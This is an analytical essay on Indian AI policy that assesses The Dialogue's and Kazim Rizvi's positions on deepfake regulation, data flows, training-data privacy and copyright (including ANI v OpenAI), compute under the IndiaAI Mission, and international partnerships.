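The staff's own view of deepfakes is in the 2023 paper, in a passage on "information disorder", which covers both deliberate and accidental falsehoods. Shekar and colleagues worried most about high-stakes subjects such as elections and health, and spread the blame along the whole chain:

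- Developers may fail to foresee that their tools will produce deepfakes, train them on false data, or skip tests of whether someone could trick the system into producing falsehoods. Where developers use human feedback to adjust a model, bad actors can feed it lies.
- Deployers face the problem of scale, because they deal directly with more people than they can monitor.
- Members of the public pass false content on.

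The paper leans towards some form of labelling. It warns that people will struggle to tell true from false unless developers build in a technical measure to help them, partly because AI text lacks the typos that used to give fakes away. It is pessimistic about detection at scale. The passage sets no deadline for removing content.

Its main weakness is that it treats deepfakes as a problem of people being deceived. A fake speech by a politician does harm if voters think it is real, but a fake sexual image can ruin someone's life even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Labels and a better-informed public do little about that harm.

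MeitY notified the final rules on 10 February 2026 and they took effect on 20 February. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted that this gave platforms ten days to comply. The ministry had dropped the 10% label, limited the rules to audio and visual content, and excluded routine edits such as colour correction and transcription. These changes were close to what the roundtable had asked for, but WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* also counted them as partial adoption of its own advice. WITNESS, an international human rights organisation that works with video, had submitted its comments a month before the roundtable met. Outsiders cannot tell whether The Dialogue's event influenced the final rules.

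The rules also became tougher. Platforms must now act on takedown orders within three hours, or two for intimate images, and must use automated measures to stop synthetic content that breaks any Indian law. The requirement to use automated measures was not in the October draft, so nobody had a chance to comment on it.

More changes followed within weeks. On 30 March MeitY circulated draft Second Amendment Rules. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, these would require platforms to follow any written advisory or guideline from the ministry to keep safe harbour. According to another Mondaq analysis, each direction would have to state its legal basis and be consistent with the Act, and labels would have to stay visible throughout. The first analysis describes the duty to follow directions as a proposal, while the second describes it as already binding. If it is binding, it matters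 well beyond deepfakes, because platforms could lose safe harbour for ignoring an advisory like that of March 2024, although the ministry would have to say which law it was relying on.

### Which binding duties would they accept?

Rizvi and The Dialogue have not said which of these duties they accept and which they reject, so we can only partly test their consistency. The 2023 paper and the roundtable are reasonably consistent. The paper's concern with elections and health matches Raj's list of subjects that deserve strong labels. Its view that responsibility is shared along the whole chain fits the complaint that the draft put too much responsibility on whoever publishes the content. The paper's request for technical measures is in some tension with the roundtable's objections to broad labelling, but grading labels by risk would resolve most of it.

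The passage on information disorder does not address whether sexual deepfakes of real people warrant binding legal duties. Light-touch regulation can include such duties against specific harms, and these deepfakes are a very specific harm.

Supporters of stronger law have a good argument against relying on voluntary measures. IT for Change points out that people who use deepfakes to deceive are unlikely to declare them. It considers even compulsory labels insufficient, citing research that labels do little to make false content less persuasive and that labelling some falsehoods makes unlabelled ones more believable. It wants a separate AI law, "circuit breakers" that slow the spread of harmful synthetic content, limits on the reach of repeat offenders, audits of recommendation algorithms and more human moderators.

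Victims also have trouble getting help after the fact. *The Digital Mirage* (Kashyap, 2025) describes low conviction rates and slow cases, and proposes a dedicated law to compensate victims. The NALSAR Tech Law Forum would go further and require platforms to find and remove harmful deepfakes without waiting for notice. A victim has no contract with the person who made the image, and often none with the company whose tool produced it, so she has nothing to bargain with. At least for intimate images, the case for a binding duty to remove them quickly is very strong.

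WITNESS agrees about speed in such cases but has a different criticism of the rules, which it thinks rest on technology that does not work well enough. Detection tools give inconsistent results across file types and contexts. If a tool wrongly flagged 2% of genuine videos, a platform that received a million genuine videos a day would flag 20,000 of them, and some might be evidence of police violence or footage of a protest. The rules do not require the platform to tell the people who posted them, or to let them appeal. The same three-hour limit applies to child abuse and to alleged defamation, so a cautious platform will remove posts before checking them. The rules also let platforms give a user's identity to a private complainant without warning the user. The Internet Freedom Foundation had already raised similar fears about censorship and privacy over the October draft, according to CADE's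 *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025*.

WITNESS would rather have developers record a file's origin when their tools create it. The open standard C2PA already does this with a cryptographically signed history of the file's creation and edits. India's rules require an identifier that points to the platform's computer system, but a viewer can learn little from it about what the AI did, and the rules do not require identifiers to work across platforms. WITNESS argues that in practice the duties fall on the sites that host content, not on the companies that build the models.

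IT for Change read the same part of the draft and feared that those companies would count as intermediaries and gain safe harbour just by adding labels. The two groups disagree about how the clause would work, but on either reading the developer would bear little responsibility. In its submission on the draft, WITNESS (2025) asked for developers, deployers and platforms to share responsibility. The Dialogue's staff proposed much the same in 2023, but WITNESS wants the developers' share written into law.

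## What do they say India needs in data, computing power and foreign partners?

Rizvi first said that, for AI, India needs data to flow freely across borders. The Dialogue's staff later addressed the privacy and copyright problems of training data and suggested which international bodies India should work through.

### Data from other countries

Rizvi argued for "the more the merrier" on data in *The Importance of Data in Artificial Intelligence*, a December 2018 column for Entrepreneur India. He said that any one country's datasets are tiny compared with the world's, and that foreign data would also be more varied, which would help software tackle problems that affect all of South Asia.

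His main example was Ryanair, the European budget airline, planning a route between London and Geneva. The airline would need to know how many people already travel between the cities, how they travel, and what they would pay. With data from both places, software could compare many possible routes much more cheaply than analysts could.

But Ryanair could do this with totals, without anyone's name. A rule that kept Indians' personal data in India could still let statistics like these leave the country. His other main example, Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo, is an even weaker example of why AI needs foreign data. Rizvi used its 4–1 win over the champion Lee Sedol to show what AI can discover from data. A year before his column, Google DeepMind had published AlphaGo Zero, which studied no human games, learned only by playing itself, and beat that earlier version 100–0. Go is unusual in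 this respect, since a program can't generate real medical records by playing against itself.

The column does not mention privacy, although Rizvi did at the time. When The Dialogue released its working paper on the subject, he called for data flows together with "maintaining privacy of citizens", as quoted in CUTS's *Cross-border Data Flows Fundamental for AI Growth in India*. He also told Crayon Data that data localisation would hurt start-ups and small businesses most. This is plausible because a large company can afford a data centre in each country, while a start-up usually rents the cheapest server it can find.

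Rizvi mostly got what he wanted on localisation. The DPDP Act lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country, although rules issued in November 2025 let it require large firms to keep some data in India. But these provisions only cover data leaving India, and his argument was mainly about data coming in, which depends on other countries' laws. India can help by not provoking other governments into imposing restrictions, but it can't give an Indian developer access to European health records.

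### Training on personal data

Kazia and Kittane (2026) write in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework* that the DPDP Act is coming into force in three phases and will apply in full by May 2027. The Act generally requires a company to get someone's consent before processing their personal data, and the consent covers only a stated purpose. A hospital that collected records to treat patients would therefore usually need to ask them again before using the records to train a chatbot.

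Developers don't need consent to use personal data that people have made public themselves. If a woman writes about her diabetes on a public blog, a developer can copy the post into a training set without asking her, but would need her consent if her cousin had written the same thing about her. Shekar and colleagues set out this distinction in their 2023 paper, and note that developers train generative AI on billions of words and images from public websites. It is hard to see how a program that collects pages on that scale could tell the woman's post from her cousin's.

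Shekar and colleagues think consent works poorly for generative AI because the processing is too complex for the consent model and it is often unclear whether consent is legitimate. They want people to have some other way to control the data that developers train on, but they don't specify one in the passage.

They also doubt that the rights to correct or erase data will work in practice. If the woman deletes her post after training, the developer can remove it from the dataset, but the finished model may still reproduce what it learned. They cite Shekar and Rizvi's Moneycontrol column when making a related point, that a system trained on old data will not reflect a person's recent use of the right to be forgotten. This is one of the few places where the staff's work on privacy draws directly on Rizvi's.

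Other privacy risks begin when people use a chatbot. Some services recorded every prompt for further training and offered no way to opt out. Shekar and colleagues say that both the lack of such privacy settings and users' ignorance cause harm. As an example of ignorance, they cite a Samsung employee who disclosed confidential information to a chatbot. Privacy settings are probably a better remedy than warnings, since they protect people who have never read one.

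The exemption for self-published data deserves more criticism than it gets in the paper. Shekar and colleagues use the idea of "contextual integrity", which means that information can be harmless in one setting and damaging in another. Someone who posted a CV in 2012 to find a job did not agree to have a chatbot repeat it to strangers. The Act exempts the CV because its owner published it, but under contextual integrity her reason for publishing it would matter. They acknowledge that public information can still raise privacy concerns, but they do not ask Parliament to narrow the exemption.

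### Copyright

Developers also copy a lot of text that other people own. India's Copyright Act allows some copying as "fair dealing" for a closed list of purposes, including private or personal use and research. The legal question is whether training a commercial model fits any of them.

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI over this in 2024. On 24 July 2026, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court refused to stop OpenAI from using ANI's articles while the case continues. According to Thyagarajan, in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the judge provisionally found that the training was fair dealing and that developing a model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. He also thought an injunction would harm the models being developed in India.

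ANI has appealed. It argues that the judge stretched "private or personal use, including research" to cover commercial exploitation on a huge scale, as Srivastava (2026) reported in *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI reply on ANI plea to temporarily restrain ChatGPT*. It also asks why OpenAI pays publishers such as the Financial Times for licences if training is free. This supports ANI's case but doesn't settle it, since a company may pay to avoid a lawsuit or to get articles from behind a paywall. ANI's stronger point is that OpenAI describes ANI's articles as a minuscule part of its training data, which makes it hard to believe that losing them would set back Indian AI. The court listed the appeal for 5 December 2026.

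The government has been considering a compulsory licence for training AI on copyrighted work. A committee led by the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed it in December 2025 in *One Nation, One License, One Payment*. Developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawful access to and would pay royalties under rules set by law. Owners could not refuse. The content industry had unanimously asked the committee for voluntary licensing, in which each owner can bargain or say no, and most technology firms had wanted an exception that let them train without paying.

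Justice Bansal's worry about cost applies much more to voluntary licensing than to the committee's plan, under which a developer would need one licence instead of thousands. The plan would also help small Indian developers, which can't afford deals like those OpenAI makes with newspapers.

Owners of training text might get very little from royalties. Suppose a developer earned 1 billion rupees in India and paid 2% of that, or 20 million rupees, in royalties. If the money were split by volume of text, a news agency that supplied 0.01% of the training text would receive 2,000 rupees. A formula that gave more weight to costly reporting could pay the agency more, but someone would have to decide whose work counts as costly.

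Creators have objections besides money. The digital rights group SFLC.in complained in *Comments on DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright (Part 1)* that creators could not opt out. It added that the plan ignores open licences, under which programmers share code on condition that others share what they make from it. Takshashila (2026), another Indian think tank, preferred to let developers use publicly accessible data unless the owner opts out, and to leave private datasets to commercial deals. News publishers have not treated Justice Bansal's order as settling the matter. *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), an opinion article in Hindustan Times, warned developers against reading the order as permission.

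The plan has stalled. The committee promised a second working paper by February 2026 but had not prepared it by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Its first paper did not settle whether existing law permits training. If the appeal court upholds Justice Bansal's view, developers will have little reason to pay anyone until Parliament changes the law.

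Shekar and colleagues wrote their paper before the lawsuit and the licence proposal. They say that putting copyrighted material into a dataset without a contract or notice would infringe copyright, with a possible exception for research bodies, journalists, museums, archives and libraries. They want developers to test for infringement, and deployers to find out what a product was trained on before buying it. But a page later they call it "completely fine to use copyrighted content" as long as a model that may reproduce it also displays sources and disclaimers. These statements conflict, and ANI and OpenAI could each quote the paper in court. The paper needed to choose one position, because naming a source does not replace the owner's permission where the law requires it.

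They are more useful on a conflict between two of their aims, reducing bias and protecting copyright. A developer who wants to reduce bias needs a more diverse dataset, which will probably contain more copyrighted work. They also note that compensation is unclear, the problem the committee later tried to solve. Their paper does not show whether they would support the committee's solution.

### Computing power and Indian models

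The IndiaAI Mission is the government's main attempt to supply Indian developers with computing power. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,372 crore rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion, over five years. It subsidises the use of processors that private companies run. By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 processors in the scheme and had selected 12 teams to build Indian models, including Sarvam AI and BharatGen, which both work on Indian languages.

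Private plans are much larger. In *India, AI and America's new 'Global South' strategy*, Ratna lists data centres of several gigawatts planned by the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, partnerships between the Tata Group and the American companies OpenAI and AMD, and a $600 million fundraising for the AI infrastructure firm Neysa. If each of the Mission's 38,000 processors drew 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, together they would need about 57 megawatts, or around 6% of one gigawatt. The Mission's value therefore lies less in its total capacity than in who gets to use it, since a university group working on a language with few paying customers is unlikely to outbid a bank for time on a commercial cluster.

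In the Crayon Data interview, more than five years before the Mission, Rizvi thought Indian developers might have to get computing power, like data, from abroad. He also wanted India to build its own capacity to meet domestic needs. He said engineers should learn how others make a technology, take the process apart, and rebuild it using what they have learned.

In today's terms, this sounds like adapting foreign models first and building Indian ones later. That order makes sense for a small company, which can retrain an existing model on Tamil text for a fraction of the cost of building one. But if the original developer included little Tamil in the training data, the retrained model may still handle the language clumsily and at high cost, so some languages may need Indian models built from scratch.

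Shekar and colleagues want principles that support "home-grown AI innovations to serve worldwide", and they list translation into many languages among AI's benefits for education. Their aim is more to export AI than to do without other countries, since a company that hopes to sell abroad needs foreign customers and rules that those customers recognise.

### International rules and India's partners

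This is partly why the 2023 paper recommends that India work with other governments. Different rules in each country raise costs for companies that operate in several, and regulators can learn from each other's mistakes. Shekar and colleagues propose a "Trinity thumb rule", under which any action a country takes on AI should serve safety, cooperation and growth without giving up one for another.

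The rule gives little help when these aims conflict. Suppose that testers find that an Indian medical chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses. Withdrawing it would be safe but would cost the company growth. Warning foreign regulators would be cooperative, and might end its sales abroad. The authors hope for solutions in which every aim gains, but a regulator needs to know which one to put first when there are none. (In this case it should surely be safety.)

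They add that countries should have some discretion in applying shared principles, with fair procedures for exemptions, and should consult companies on rules for each sector. They suggest four places for India to promote all this:

- The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that India chaired in 2023. The authors thought that countries already agreed on enough principles to start a conversation there. In 2024 the group merged its work with that of the OECD.
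- The Quad, which brings together India, the United States, Japan and Australia. Its members had expressed interest in cooperating on responsible AI but, as the authors acknowledge, had trouble agreeing on how to govern it.
- UNESCO, whose 193 members had adopted an agreement on AI ethics with principles like fairness and inclusion. The authors wanted India to offer their framework as a way to put those principles into practice.
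- The OECD Development Centre, which India had joined and which could carry the framework to developing countries.

UNESCO has the widest reach, but agreements among 193 countries tend to be vague. With only four members, the Quad could agree on more detailed rules, but rules that suit three rich countries and India may not suit Kenya. The authors believe that India sets a benchmark for the rest of the Global South. India made a similar claim to leadership when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first of the global AI summits to be held in a developing country.

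The United States has a more commercial idea of partnership. The Trump administration planned to export American chips, models, software and standards as a package to countries that joined its AI alliance, partly to stop them from choosing Chinese products. On 16 September 2025 Rizvi joined an online panel about this approach, held by the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF. The other panellists came from the chipmaker Qualcomm, the Carnegie Endowment and The DoT Network. In *What It Will Take to Bring the Global South into the US AI Alliance*, the panel's moderator, Omaar (2025), argued that partners would stay only if Washington helped them build local capacity, served their development goals and guaranteed lasting access to the technology. Rizvi's place on the panel is not evidence that he shared the host's views.

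China has since made its own offer, and 29 countries agreed in Shanghai in July 2026 to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Even so, innovation ministers from the G20, including those of India and China, issued a joint statement on emerging technologies that September.

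### Openness and self-reliance

India's government also wants to depend less on other countries, which is in tension with open data. ORF America, in *Sovereign data strategies*, describes a policy of both restricting what others can do with Indians' data and accumulating data for use and sharing. Rizvi told Crayon Data that innovation does not happen "in silos". He wanted a Make in India for AI, and thought India would achieve this self-reliance through access to the world's data and engineers.

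This is convincing for skills and published research, but less so for products that nobody outside the company can take apart. If a developer releases a model's trained parameters, an Indian start-up can download, study and change the model. If the start-up only rents access to a closed model, it learns how to use the model but little about how to make one, and the supplier can raise the price or cut off access. India could trade openly on those terms for years and get better at using foreign models without getting much closer to building its own.

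Free data flows also tend to help whoever has the most computing power, which is rarely an Indian company. Panellists quoted in Digital Watch's *Regulating Open Data* warned that badly designed openness could strengthen foreign cloud providers, and suggested linking open data to domestic research and start-ups. Rizvi could accept this and still argue that data should move freely across borders. His 2018 argument lacks a way to turn access to data into the ability to build AI, and the panellists' suggestion would supply one.

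A separate problem is that an alliance with the United States could make India less open. Rizvi wanted Indian engineers to learn from the rest of the world and expected India to catch up by learning from foreign systems, but the American plan aims to keep its partners away from Chinese technology. India might still accept that limit in return for a reliable supply of chips and help in building its own models, though it would then have fewer foreign systems to learn from.
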